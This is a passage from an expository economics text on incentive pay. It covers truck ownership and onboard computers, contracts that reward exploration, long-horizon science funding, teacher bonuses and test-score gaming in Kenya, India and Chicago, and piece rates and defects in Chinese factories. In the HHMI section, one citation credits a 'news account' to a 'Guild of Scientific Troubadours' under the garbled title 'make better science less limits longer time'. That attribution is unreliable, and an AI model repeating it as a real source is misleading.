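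The more direct calculation uses only the 426 of 3,676 segments that had both kinds of driver in both years. A simpler calculation on all the segments gives an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Baker and Hubbard expected this, because nearly half of the segments had no owner-drivers in either year and so could not lose any. On short hauls, the relation is the opposite of the predicted one in most of their estimates, which they attribute to grouping dissimilar trips together. The effect on long hauls is fairly secure, but how much of the whole decline it explains is less certain.

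The computers also seem to have changed how people drove. Long-haul trucks with trip recorders travelled further per gallon than those without, by 0.29 miles for company drivers and 0.13 miles for owner-drivers. Both figures may include the benefit of better engine maintenance, so Baker and Hubbard attribute only the difference of 0.16 miles per gallon to better driving by company drivers. With fuel at a dollar a gallon, that difference was worth about $620 a year for a truck that covered 100,000 miles. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and there is no such difference for the more expensive computers.

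On medium and long hauls, company drivers without computers used no more fuel per mile than owner-drivers without them, which does not fit the idea that owners drive better. Companies probably fitted computers first where careless driving was costing them most, so the drivers they left unmonitored may have been the careful ones. That explanation is reasonable, but the fuel data cannot confirm it.

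Trucking companies' pay practices also depart from Proposition 2. Drivers' pay on trips between cities usually depended on miles driven or the load's revenue, whether or not they owned the truck. Under the strict version of the model, a company driver whose care nobody could measure should have earned a fixed wage. Perhaps driving more miles only partly competes with driving carefully, in which case some output pay is consistent with the model. Companies may also have needed to pay for miles because drivers who are out of sight for days would otherwise drive less.

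Holmström and Milgrom argue that drivers don't own all the trucks because ownership exposes them to risk. Baker and Hubbard argue instead that driver ownership leads to costly bargaining over return loads. The type of trailer helps to distinguish the two explanations. Trailers for logs, livestock or grain rarely find a return load, so their drivers have little to bargain over. Among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base in 1987, owners drove 28.6 percent of those with trailers of this kind and 20.8 percent of the others. On medium and long hauls, the spread of computers also reduced driver ownership mainly among trucks that could expect a return load. Risk alone would explain these differences only if owning a truck that pulls logs were less risky than owning one that pulls general goods.

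The trucking evidence therefore supports the part of the model about drivers' care. When that care became easier to measure, companies had less need to make drivers bear the cost of wear on their trucks. The evidence gives less support to the claim that risk is the main drawback of ownership.

### Paying for exploration

Ownership can protect a truck because the truck has a future value that its owner can sell. An agent usually can't sell the knowledge gained from exploration in the same way, but that knowledge affects later results, and a principal can wait for those results before paying. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) derives the form that this pay should take.

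His model has two periods, so work in the first can improve choices in the second. The 1991 model does not allow for this. In each period the agent can use a familiar method, try a new one or slack off, and the result is either a success or a failure. Everyone can see the result, but only the agent knows which method produced it. The familiar method succeeds with a known probability p. The new method's expected probability of success, q, is initially below p, but one success with it raises the estimate to s, which is above p.

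An agent who explores tries the new method, keeps it if it succeeds and returns to the familiar one if it fails. The expected number of successes is q + qs + (1 − q)p, compared with 2p for an agent who uses the familiar method twice. Exploring is better when

q ≥ p / (1 + s − p).

The right-hand side is smaller than p, so it can be worth trying a method that will probably do worse today.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, turned the model into a game about prospecting for gold. In each of two rounds, the player visits one of two mountains or stays home at no cost. Mountain 1 costs 0.25 nuggets per visit and yields 100 nuggets half the time. In one version of the game, Mountain 2 costs 0.75 nuggets per visit and has a 35 percent chance of being rich. If it is rich, it yields 100 nuggets on every visit. Otherwise it yields nothing.

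Exploring produces an average of 35 nuggets in the first round, compared with 50 from Mountain 1. In the second round it produces an average of 67.5, compared with 50, because the player now knows which mountain to choose. The total is 102.5 compared with 100, so exploring is worthwhile, as the formula predicts for any q above a third.

Now suppose the player receives a tenth of all the gold. A player who is indifferent to risk goes to Mountain 1 twice, because exploring would add 0.25 nuggets to expected pay but about 0.68 to costs. If the player instead receives a tenth of the gold from the second round only, exploring leaves 5.57 nuggets after costs (6.75 minus 1.18), compared with 4.50 for going to Mountain 1 twice and 4.75 for staying at home before going to Mountain 1. The player explores, even though the same share now covers only half as much gold. Ederer and Manso calculate that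 a share of all the gold would have to rise from 10 to 27 percent to make the player explore.

In this example, the late payment works because it removes the penalty for a poor first round but keeps the reward for what the player learned there. A fixed wage removes both, so a player who thinks only of money stays at home.

Manso derived the cheapest contract that makes an agent explore. Under his formulas, the agent in the game earns nothing for success in the first round, half a nugget for a success that follows a failure, and about 6.4 nuggets for two successes in a row. The expected pay is about 2.4 nuggets. An early success earns nothing because it is more likely to come from Mountain 1. Two successes in a row are better evidence of exploring, since an explorer gets them 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for someone who stays on Mountain 1.

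An early failure is also evidence of exploring, because an explorer fails in the first round 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent on Mountain 1. In the game, early failure is slightly weaker evidence than two successes, so the best contract does not pay for it. When the new method is so unlikely to work at first that early failure is the stronger evidence, the best contract may pay the agent for failing. It then also needs a larger reward for later success, because an agent can also fail by doing nothing. Under such a contract, an agent who fails twice can earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. These payments are not insurance, since Manso's agent is indifferent to risk.

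Exploration is also harder to motivate when the principal cannot commit to a long-term contract. Manso shows that a series of one-period contracts can motivate routine work as well as a long contract can. For exploration, one-period contracts always cost more, and they cannot motivate it at all if the new method takes much more effort than the familiar one. Rewarding first-period success pushes the agent towards the familiar method, and rewarding first-period failure encourages slacking. Threatening to dismiss an agent who fails discourages slacking but also makes the familiar method more attractive, so whether it helps depends on which temptation is stronger.

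Manso compares his model with Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model because in both, pay can pull effort towards the wrong activity. In the 1991 model, a useful task has no performance measure, and the principal may have to weaken the incentive for the measured one. In Manso's model, exploration improves measured performance, but only later and only if it succeeds. The principal can therefore keep strong incentives and change their timing. Holmström's 1989 argument is closer to the multitask model. He held that innovation calls for weak incentives because its results are so hard to measure.

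Later work also uses ownership as an incentive. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, 2016) studies a principal who hires an agent of unknown ability to test whether a project is worth pursuing. One optimal contract sells the project to the agent and promises to buy back the output at prices that rise over time. Owning the project gives the agent a reason to persevere. The prices rise because each failed trial makes success look less likely, which weakens the agent's motive to continue.

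### The lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso's main experiment tests whether pay that starts late makes people explore. Their laboratory studies had 379 participants in total. Each player ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the stand's location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar content and lemon content from more than six million possible combinations. After each period, players learned their profit and received one piece of customer feedback, for example that the lemonade was too sweet.

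A letter from the stand's previous manager recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district. The manager had never tried another location and warned that other places might call for a very different recipe. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade at the school. A player who moved to the school had to change at least two other choices before profits matched those from the manager's recipe, so the first attempts there usually looked like a mistake. Refining the recipe in the business district brought small, dependable gains.

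Ederer and Manso randomly assigned players to different kinds of pay. The 51 players on a fixed wage earned 50 francs, the experiment's currency, in each period. The 46 on performance pay received half of their profits from all 20 periods. The 47 on the *exploration contract* received nothing for the first ten periods and half of their profits from the last ten.

| | Fixed wage | Performance pay | Exploration contract |
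|---|---|---|---|
| Sold at the school in the last period | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Chose a new location, periods 1–10 | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| Average profit per period (francs) | 102 | 96 | 111 |
| Profit in the last period (francs) | 120 | 111 | 140 |
| Time on each decision (seconds) | 24 | 30 | 31 |

Players under the exploration contract did better than those under either alternative, with statistically significant differences in final location and profit. They were also paid less on average, so the contract cost the principal less. The advantage of a fixed wage over performance pay is less certain. The difference in final location is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the difference in final profit could easily be due to chance.

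The two weaker contracts failed for different reasons. Players on performance pay worked hard, but they spent their effort adjusting the previous manager's recipe. Players on a fixed wage tried new locations more often but less systematically. Ederer and Manso gave everyone a table for recording choices and results, but only 55 percent of the fixed-wage group kept careful records, compared with 82 percent under the exploration contract. Among fixed-wage players, 65 percent of those who kept good records ended at the school, compared with 47 percent of those who did not, though the groups are too small for this difference to be conclusive.

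People under the exploration contract earned nothing for the first ten periods, yet they spent more time on their decisions in those periods than the fixed-wage group and were more likely to record them. Standard models of repeated effort imply that they should have slacked off, but they had a reason to work because what they learned would raise their pay later.

Under performance pay, more cautious players explored less, were less likely to find the school and made lower final profits. Caution made no significant difference under the other two contracts. Ederer and Manso warn that cautious players may differ from others in ways the experiment did not measure, because it randomly assigned only pay.

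Two more groups worked under the exploration contract, but the experiment ended early for players whose profits over the first ten periods came to less than 800 francs. In one of these groups, players who lost their stand received 250 francs in compensation, like a "golden parachute." The threat of termination reduced exploration. In the first ten periods, players chose a new location 47 percent of the time under the threat without compensation and 59 percent with it, compared with 82 percent when there was no threat. Among those who were allowed to finish, 45 percent ended at the school without compensation and 65 percent with it.

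The threat has a clear effect, but the effect of compensation is weaker than the final percentages suggest. Those percentages leave out the players who lost their stands, 13 of 71 under the plain threat and 21 of 78 with compensation. If we count all players by their location at the halfway point, compensation makes no significant difference to how many found the school, although it still increases the number of attempts at other locations. Ederer and Manso also chose the size of the threat, setting the threshold at a level a player could reach without exploring, so players who followed the safe recipe were sure to keep their stands.

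The contract itself might have influenced the main result by acting as a hint, since a person who earns nothing for ten periods may guess that the experimenter wants exploration. In a further test, 70 players saw both the performance-pay contract and the exploration contract, and a die roll decided which one applied. The results hardly changed. The school was the final location for 69 percent of players who drew the exploration contract, compared with 39 percent of the others.

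Ederer and Manso also had 30 people play the gold game. When Mountain 2 had a 35 percent chance of being rich, 24 of them tried it first under the exploration contract, 9 under performance pay and 3 on a fixed wage. Most of the players on a fixed wage stayed at home. The principal's expected profit was 91.2 nuggets with the exploration contract and 87.2 with performance pay. When the chance was only 5 percent, performance pay was clearly better, at 75.5 nuggets compared with 59.5, because many players under the exploration contract stayed at home for the unpaid first round.

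Ederer and Manso designed the lemonade stand experiment so that a better location existed and players had time to find it. The experiment is good evidence that the timing of pay changes how much people explore, but it doesn't show how often exploration is worthwhile outside the laboratory. Where a new method has poor prospects, the exploration contract wastes the early periods.

The experiment has also gone a long time without an independent replication. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered one with two colleagues, using all five kinds of pay. They planned for at least 379 participants in Shanghai and later added at least 144 in the United States for the three main contracts. When they last updated the entry, in March 2026, the study was still under way, with an end date of 15 April 2026. They had posted no results, and none appear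 to have been published since. The evidence for the original three-way comparison therefore comes from 144 people, with support from the smaller tests that Ederer and Manso ran themselves.

### Scientists with longer to fail

Two large funders of academic biology in the United States offer terms that resemble the contracts in the experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically awards grants for three to five years. Applicants describe specific projects in detail, reviewers want to see preliminary results, and renewal is hard to get after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation, appoints scientists for five years and usually renews them at least once. It funds people instead of projects, so scientists can drop an idea that isn't working. Its first review is lenient, and those who lose their appointment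 receive two more years of funding while they look for other support.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third and had strong evidence within four years. It won him a share of the Nobel Prize in 2007. Capecchi later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had good results in time. Most scientists in his position would presumably have dropped the project.

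Azoulay and colleagues tracked the work of 73 scientists appointed by HHMI between 1993 and 1995 until 2006, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a news account of the study. They compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than this comparison group, and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. Their topics also changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

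The main difficulty with the study is that HHMI looks for scientists who are about to do outstanding work. If its judges are good at this, their choices would have outperformed other prizewinners under any funding. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists on the criteria HHMI uses, and compared how each group's output changed over time. These methods can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for promise that the judges saw in an interview or a research plan and that no database contains.

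Azoulay and colleagues answer this objection partly by counting failures. HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. If they were simply better than their peers, they should have had fewer such flops, whereas taking more risks should have produced more. The argument is weaker than it looks because they published 39 percent more papers, so the proportion of flops was about the same. The change in their research topics is a stronger sign of exploration, together with an increase in their best papers that was much larger than the increase in papers overall.

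Even if the appointment caused the difference, the longer horizon may not have been the reason. HHMI support can also bring more money, closer contact with other leading scientists, better students and a reputation that attracts citations. Azoulay and colleagues examined these possibilities as far as their data allowed. HHMI provides long appointments, freedom and detailed feedback together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

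## Do teachers paid for test scores teach to the test?

"Teaching to the test" can mean three things. In *neglect*, a teacher shifts time from untested to tested material, so students learn less of what the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this when the two kinds of teaching are substitutes. In a *narrow gain*, the teacher adds hours of drilling without cutting anything, so tested skills improve and other learning stays the same. In *manipulation*, the teacher raises scores without teaching anything, for example by giving out answers or keeping weak students away from the exam.

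A school authority should care whether paying for test scores leads teachers to neglect untested skills or only produces a narrow gain in tested ones. Neglect harms students, while a narrow gain may be poor value for money but leaves them no worse off. To tell the two apart, researchers need comparison schools and a measure of learning that does not affect teachers' pay. Randomised trials in Kenya and India had both.

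### Prizes in Kenya

Kenya's education ministry set teachers' pay by education and experience and found it hard to dismiss them. When researchers made unannounced visits to primary schools in the west of the country, about 20 percent of teachers were absent. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) evaluates a scheme in which a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered teachers there prizes for exam results. The scheme ran in 1998 and 1999 in 50 schools, chosen at random from 100 that the ministry considered especially in need of help. The other 50 were the comparison group.

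The charity gave goods because cash seemed less acceptable locally. Prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21 to 43 percent of a typical teacher's monthly salary. A school could win for a high average score on the district's government exams or for a large improvement. Every teacher of grades 4 to 8 in a winning school received the same prize, and 24 of the 50 schools won.

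The designers tried to prevent manipulation. The scheme counted only students who had enrolled before it began, so schools gained nothing by recruiting better ones. It gave students who missed the exam 15 marks out of 100 on each multiple-choice paper, probably less than they would earn by guessing, and zero on the English essay. This gave teachers a reason to keep weak students in school.

By the second year, schools in the scheme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula than the comparison schools. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and a gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

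More students taking the exam accounted for 64 percent of the gain. Some had been skipping it because it cost about $2, and the share who took it rose by 7 percentage points. The average mark was 38, while an absent student counted for about 13 on average across the seven subjects. Each additional student who took the exam therefore added about 25 marks, or 2.06 standard deviations, so the 7-point rise added 0.144 standard deviations to the average. Those who took the exam also scored about 1.7 marks higher, which added another 0.080. The charity had hoped to keep children in school, but the dropout rate did not change.

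The charity also set its own exam, which did not count toward the prizes. In the second year, after allowing for earlier scores, students in the scheme did 0.14 standard deviations better than the comparison group on the government exam and 0.02 worse on the charity's exam. The gain on the government exam was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the difference on the charity's exam was indistinguishable from zero. The government exam was almost entirely multiple choice, while the charity's exam that year mostly asked students to fill in blanks. A year earlier, when both exams were multiple choice, the scheme had small and similar effects on the two.

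Teachers' behaviour is consistent with a narrow gain in test scores. Headmasters of schools in the scheme were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report extra test-preparation sessions in the second year. Teachers' attendance and classroom methods did not improve. Of the teachers surveyed, 75 percent said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but students in schools with and without the scheme reported about the same amount.

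However, the difference between the effects on the two exams is not itself statistically significant, and the estimate for the charity's exam is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.11. The trial therefore cannot rule out modest neglect or a modest improvement in wider learning.

The advantage on the prize formula and the extra participation both disappeared when the prizes stopped. It is less clear whether the learning faded too. An earlier working paper by Glewwe and colleagues reported that students did not retain their gains, and J-PAL's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya*, a summary from a network of researchers who run such trials, also reports no long-run effect. But in the published paper, the estimate for the government exam a year after the scheme was still positive, at 0.09, and too imprecise to distinguish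 full retention from complete loss.

### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

A trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh found wider gains. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government primary schools representative of the state's rural schools. In 100 schools, teachers' bonuses depended on their own students. In another 100, all teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the school's average. The remaining 100 had no bonus.

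The scheme paid 500 rupees, about $11, for each percentage point of improvement in average maths and language scores. In the first year, only improvement beyond 5 percent counted, because children forget material over the summer and the starting scores were probably too low. The average bonus was about 3 percent of a year's salary, or roughly a third of a month's, similar in size to the Kenyan prizes.

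After two years, students in the bonus schools scored higher than the comparison group by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also scored higher by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, two subjects that earned no bonus. In the first year, teachers learned of the science and social studies tests only a week beforehand. In the second year, they knew in advance that these tests would not count towards the bonus, so the second-year results are the better test for neglect.

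Muralidharan and Sundararaman also looked for signs that teachers had drilled their students. Students in bonus schools improved about as much on new questions as on ones their teachers could have seen in an earlier exam. In five of six comparisons, they improved about as much on open questions as on multiple-choice ones. They did better on questions in the textbook's usual format and on "conceptual" ones, which tested the same knowledge in an unfamiliar way.

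The gains on conceptual questions are weaker evidence than they appear, because those questions made up about 30 percent of the exams that determined the bonus. The gains suggest that teachers will teach for understanding when the exam rewards it, but they are little evidence of what happens to understanding that no exam measures. The science and social studies results are more direct evidence of that, although some of those questions were multiple choice, so better exam technique could explain part of the gain.

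Students in bonus schools did better in science and social studies mainly because they had become better at language and maths. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman allowed for that improvement, the bonus had little further effect, so teachers had apparently done nothing extra for the unrewarded subjects. In the second year, the remaining difference in science was −0.05, significant only at the 10 percent level. That could be chance or a faint sign that teachers had cut back on science. If they had, the benefit of better reading outweighed the loss.

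This benefit raises B₁, the value of tested teaching, in the formula for the best α, so a stronger bonus is worthwhile even when teaching one subject takes time from the other.

Classroom observers saw no difference between what teachers did in bonus schools and in other schools, and teachers in both groups were absent about a quarter of the time. But when interviewers asked how they had prepared students for the exams, 16 percent of teachers in bonus schools mentioned extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5 percent in other schools, and 30 percent mentioned practice tests, compared with 14 percent. Students of teachers who reported these activities also had larger score gains, which makes the reports more believable. The Kenyan teachers' unsupported claims about homework are still a reason for caution, and in India too, students of teachers who claimed to have set more homework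 did not have significantly larger gains.

### Why the trials differ

Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that a bonus is less dangerous where teachers do little work on flat pay. In the home contractor model, T̄ is then small, so there is little unpaid effort for the bonus to divert. This may explain why neither trial found clear neglect. It does not explain why the Indian gains were broader, because teacher absence was almost as high in Kenya.

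The exams are a more likely reason, because the Indian ones were probably better aligned, in George Baker's sense, with what a school authority values. A specialist testing firm supplied them and deliberately included unfamiliar questions. The Kenyan prizes depended on district exams that closely copied the national school-leaving exam. Glewwe and colleagues report that the Kenyan scheme's largest effects were on the geography, history and religion exam, which depends most on memorisation.

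The formulas also gave teachers different ways to raise the score. In Kenya, persuading an absent student to take the exam was worth about 25 marks, far more than a teacher could expect to add by teaching that student better. In India, teachers had little to gain except by raising scores, because a student who missed the final exam counted as no improvement in the first year and as a loss of 5 points in the second. Exam attendance there did not differ between the groups.

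Kenyan teachers also shared their prizes across a whole school, which weakens the reward for any one teacher's work. In India, schools with individual bonuses were 0.28 standard deviations ahead after two years, compared with 0.15 for schools with shared bonuses. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level.

The trials also measured unrewarded learning differently. The Kenyan formula covered all seven subjects in the government exams, which left no unrewarded subject to test, so the researchers used an exam in a different format. The schemes differed in so many ways that two trials cannot show which difference mattered most.

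### Threats in Chicago

School accountability in the United States has often relied on threats instead of bonuses. From the 1996–97 school year, Chicago put an elementary school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students met national norms in reading on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. Schools that did not improve risked having their staff dismissed or reassigned. Students in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to repeat the year if they missed the minimum score in reading or maths and failed again after summer school.

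Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared students' scores before and after Chicago's policy change. The whole city adopted the policy at once, so there was no comparison group within it. But scores in other large midwestern cities stayed roughly flat while Chicago's rose. By 2000, Chicago's scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the predicted level in maths and 0.2 in reading, according to *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob's summary for general readers in Education Next.

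Chicago's students also took a state exam, which carried no penalties. Their scores on it kept rising, but no faster than before the policy. Jacob estimates that state scores in the city's highest-achieving schools dropped by roughly 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.13 in maths.

This could be neglect, but it could also be that the state exam put more weight on problem-solving, or that students may have stopped trying hard on an exam that no longer seemed to matter. On the Iowa test, reading scores rose by 6.7 percentage points on the last fifth of the questions and by 3.6 on the first fifth, which suggests that students were trying harder and concentrating for longer.

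In maths, scores rose most on the skills the Iowa test weighted most heavily. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, compared with 1.7 points on estimation, interpreting data and solving word problems. Scores also rose in science and social studies, which did not count, but the gains in maths and reading were two to four times as large. Low-achieving students gained least in the subjects that did not count, and Jacob suspects that schools moved time away from those subjects for these students in particular.

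Jacob argues that narrow gains can still be worth having. A child who gets better at adding fractions has learned something, even if her score on a different exam would barely rise. This is a fair reply to critics who see no worth in gains that don't carry over to another exam, but whether the time would have been better spent on word problems depends on how much the school authority values each skill.

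### Pass marks and cheating

When a school is rated by how many students reach a pass mark, each student is in effect a separate task. If the pass mark is 50, raising one student's score from 48 to 51 improves the school's rating, while raising another's from 20 to 35 does not. As expected, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found that reading and maths scores rose noticeably for students in the middle of the range but not for the weakest, both after Chicago's 1996 reforms and after the federal No Child Left Behind Act introduced similar rules in 2002.

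The Indian bonus depended on the average gain of all students, partly to avoid this problem. Students there gained at least 0.1 standard deviations, whatever their starting rank. The contrast suggests that a school authority can prevent some neglect by changing how it combines scores, without changing the exam.

Chicago's rules also gave schools a reason to keep weak students out of the results. The scores of many students in special education did not count, and Jacob found that the share of students in special education or otherwise excluded from testing rose substantially after the reform. Schools also held back more students in grades without a promotion standard, which gave those students an extra year to prepare for the exams that mattered. Special education placements explain only a small part of the rise in scores.

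Some teachers changed students' answers. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and hardly grew the next, and whose answer sheets contained unlikely patterns, such as a block of identical answers to hard questions. Either sign can have an innocent cause, but the two rarely occur together by chance. Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year between 1993 and 2000.

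The method of detecting cheating from answer sheets could be checked in spring 2002, when the Chicago schools retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the normal exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. Classes the method had marked as the most likely cheaters had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, about twice the city average, and lost 16.2 of them on the retest. Classes with large gains but normal answer sheets kept all of their gains in reading and most of them in maths.

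Jacob and Levitt's method probably misses a good deal of cheating, so the true rate is likely to be higher than their estimate. When they simulated cheating by correcting three answers for a quarter of the students in a class, the method detected it only 4 percent of the time.

The estimate of cheating includes years before the reform, so only the increase afterwards reflects the incentives. By the strictest definition, the chance that a class had cheated on any one subject test was 1.1 percent. Probation and the promotion standard each raised that chance by roughly half a percentage point in low-scoring classes, and neither had a significant effect in high-scoring ones. This is a large response, given that no elementary school on probation lost its staff during the period. But as Jacob points out, the increase in cheating explains very little of the rise in the city's scores.

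### How often does each outcome occur?

| | Kenya | Andhra Pradesh | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded score (standard deviations) | +0.22 on the prize formula | +0.27 maths, +0.17 language | about +0.3 maths, +0.2 reading |
| Learning outside the rewarded score | No clear change on the charity's exam | +0.11 science, +0.18 social studies | Smaller gains in science and social studies; no jump on the state exam |
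| Known cheating | One school of 50 | Two cases | At least 4–5% of classrooms a year |

A fall in untested learning is the rarest of the three outcomes. The closest case is the decline in state exam scores at Chicago's best schools, which has other possible explanations. There is more evidence that teachers shift their teaching time. A Kentucky survey found that elementary teachers spent more time on maths or science in the grades where the state tested that subject. Less time on a subject should mean less learning in it, but the survey recorded hours, not what students knew.

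Studies most often find gains concentrated on what the scheme rewards. Besides the results from Kenya and Chicago, Glewwe and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing researcher Daniel Koretz that Kentucky's scheme raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the exam that determined rewards, but by much less on another exam. Among the non-experimental studies they reviewed from richer countries, some found broad improvements, but many more found narrow gains.

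Cheating has appeared in all three places, though in a small minority of classrooms. In Kenya, teachers at one school colluded with the exam's outside monitors, and the charity disqualified the school for a year. Other ways of raising scores are harder to classify. Some Virginia school districts served higher-calorie lunches on important exam days, which may well have raised scores without teaching students anything.

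Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two experiments with performance pay, in New York and Tennessee, that found no effect on students' learning. The multitask model does not predict much neglect of other tasks in such cases, because a bonus that doesn't increase effort on the rewarded task diverts little effort from the others.

### Teachers' investment in their own skills

These studies mostly measure what teachers do with skills they already have. A bonus might also change whether teachers acquire new ones, and that depends partly on how long the scheme lasts. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a permanent scheme in Kenya might have led teachers to invest in students' long-run learning, whereas their prizes were explicitly temporary. They add that Kenyan teachers often move between schools, so even under a permanent scheme, a teacher might leave before the benefit appeared. Teachers who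 move keep the skills they have gained, but they no longer benefit from their old school's later results.

The Indian teachers had more reason to look ahead, because officials told them that the scheme would probably continue, though this was not guaranteed. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that the bonus raised scores more in classes whose teachers had more education and training. Without a bonus, education and training made no detectable difference to scores. Trained teachers may know how to teach better but do so only when it pays. If so, a lasting bonus should lead more teachers to seek training by making it more valuable to them.

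The trial does not show that the bonuses led teachers to invest in their skills. It randomly assigned bonuses but not qualifications, so better-trained teachers may have differed in other ways, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman did not record whether anyone took a course because of the bonus. Muralidharan later reported that the individual bonuses had persistent effects, which would be consistent with teachers investing in their skills but could also come from students keeping what they had learned.

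## Do piece rates lower quality?

In the teacher trials, researchers had to infer neglect from exams that cover only part of what students learn. Factory work is easier to judge because an inspector can examine every unit. Employers seldom pay for that much inspection, so workers on routine jobs often know that a faulty unit won't be traced to them. Hong and colleagues used this gap between what inspectors can check and what employers usually have checked to test the multitask model in five electronics and clock factories in Fujian, China.

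### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

The experiment covered 126 workers between 2009 and 2012. They packed wall clocks and GPS attachments, pressed components into clock modules, wound metal threads and assembled alarm devices. The factories counted each worker's output but checked the quality of at most 5 percent of units, without recording who had made them. Hong and colleagues hired inspectors who, out of the workers' sight, examined every unit and recorded who had made it.

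Each group of workers took part for about three days. The first day set a baseline. On the second, a randomly chosen half received a letter offering a bonus, while the other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. On the third day the halves swapped. The bonus paid a fixed amount for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24 percent higher than baseline output. In one clock factory, workers earned 0.2 yuan for each unit beyond 700 an hour. In another group, the bonus averaged 25 yuan a day, about 40 percent of the base salary of 60 to 65 yuan.

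In the 2015 version of the study, output was 16.2 percent higher with the bonus than with the thank-you letter, and the defect rate was 72.4 percent higher. In the three factories that paid a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0 percent and defects by 97.0 percent. In the other two, which already paid piece rates, output rose by only 3.7 percent, and the rise in defects was not statistically significant. In the version published in 2018, Hong and colleagues also report a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage. Their 2013 version gives different figures (25.6 percent more output and 61.3 percent more defects), mainly because it compares the bonus with the baseline day instead of the day of the thank-you letter.

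The percentages for defects are differences in logarithms, and about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects. Because zero has no logarithm, Hong and colleagues added one ten-millionth to every defect rate. On that scale, going from no defects to a rate of 1 percent is an enormous jump, so the estimate depends heavily on how many hours were free of defects. They report that the results hold with other adjustments and with the plain defect rate. The plain averages are easier to interpret. Every worker spent about the same time under both letters, and the average defect rate was 1.23 percent with the thank-you letter and 1.63 percent with the bonus. Quality therefore fell, but defects probably rose by closer to a third than three quarters.

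| | Flat wage: thank-you letter | Flat wage: bonus | Piece rate: thank-you letter | Piece rate: bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units per hour | 89 | 117 | 576 | 595 |
| Defect rate | 2.37% | 3.16% | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| Hours in which the worker met the target | 51% | 87% | 23% | 31% |

Defects could have risen under the bonus simply because people who work faster make more mistakes. The thank-you letter offers a rough check. It raised the output of flat-wage workers by about 21 percent over the baseline, with no measurable rise in defects once Hong and colleagues allowed for differences between workers. These workers could evidently speed up a good deal without becoming careless. The bonus led them to work even faster and also gave them a reason to take less care, since a defective unit earned as much as a good one. The check is only rough because the unadjusted average of defects did rise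 a little after the letter.

Even after subtracting defects, output was higher with the bonus. Whether the factories gained overall depends on what a defect costs. A clock that fails in a customer's home may cost the maker much more than the profit on one clock.

### Why earlier pay matters

The agent's two conditions for effort, C₁ = α for quantity and C₂ = 0 for quality, may explain why the two groups responded differently. For a worker who already earns a piece rate of α₀, a bonus of α₁ per unit changes the quantity condition from C₁ = α₀ to C₁ = α₀ + α₁ but does not change the quality condition.

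In the worked example from the model's derivation, equal increases in the rate change effort by the same amount, whatever the rate was before, so earlier pay does not yet matter. Hong and colleagues therefore also assume that the marginal cost of effort rises faster the harder a person already works. Going from a brisk pace to a frantic one is harder than going from a relaxed pace to a brisk one.

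If the term ¼(t₁ − 1)⁴ is added to the cost in the worked example, a new piece rate of 1 raises a fixed-wage worker's effort on quantity by 0.76 and cuts effort on quality by 0.38. For a worker who already earns a piece rate of 1, a further increase of 1 raises effort on quantity by only 0.31 and cuts effort on quality by 0.15.

On this account, the piece-rate workers responded little because their original pay had already given them a reason to hurry, and any resulting loss of quality had happened before the experiment began. Their small response is therefore not evidence that piece rates are harmless. Measuring the loss of quality would require observing the same workers on a flat wage, which the experiment did not do. The piece-rate workers made far fewer defects than the flat-wage workers, but the two groups did different jobs.

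That difference also weakens the comparison between the groups. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the bonus but not the underlying form of pay. Three of the four piece-rate groups did the same task at one firm, pressing components into clock modules, which may have left little room for error. They reply that each factory chose its form of pay to suit its main products, and that these were side jobs.

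The bonus may also have been a weaker incentive for the piece-rate workers. They met the target in only 31 percent of their bonus hours, and a worker who expects to miss it gets no bonus for making a few more units. Dropping the workers who never reached the target does not change the results, but many of those who remain seldom reached it. The data fit the idea that people on piece rates already work near their limit, but do not rule out these other explanations.

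### Where quality held up

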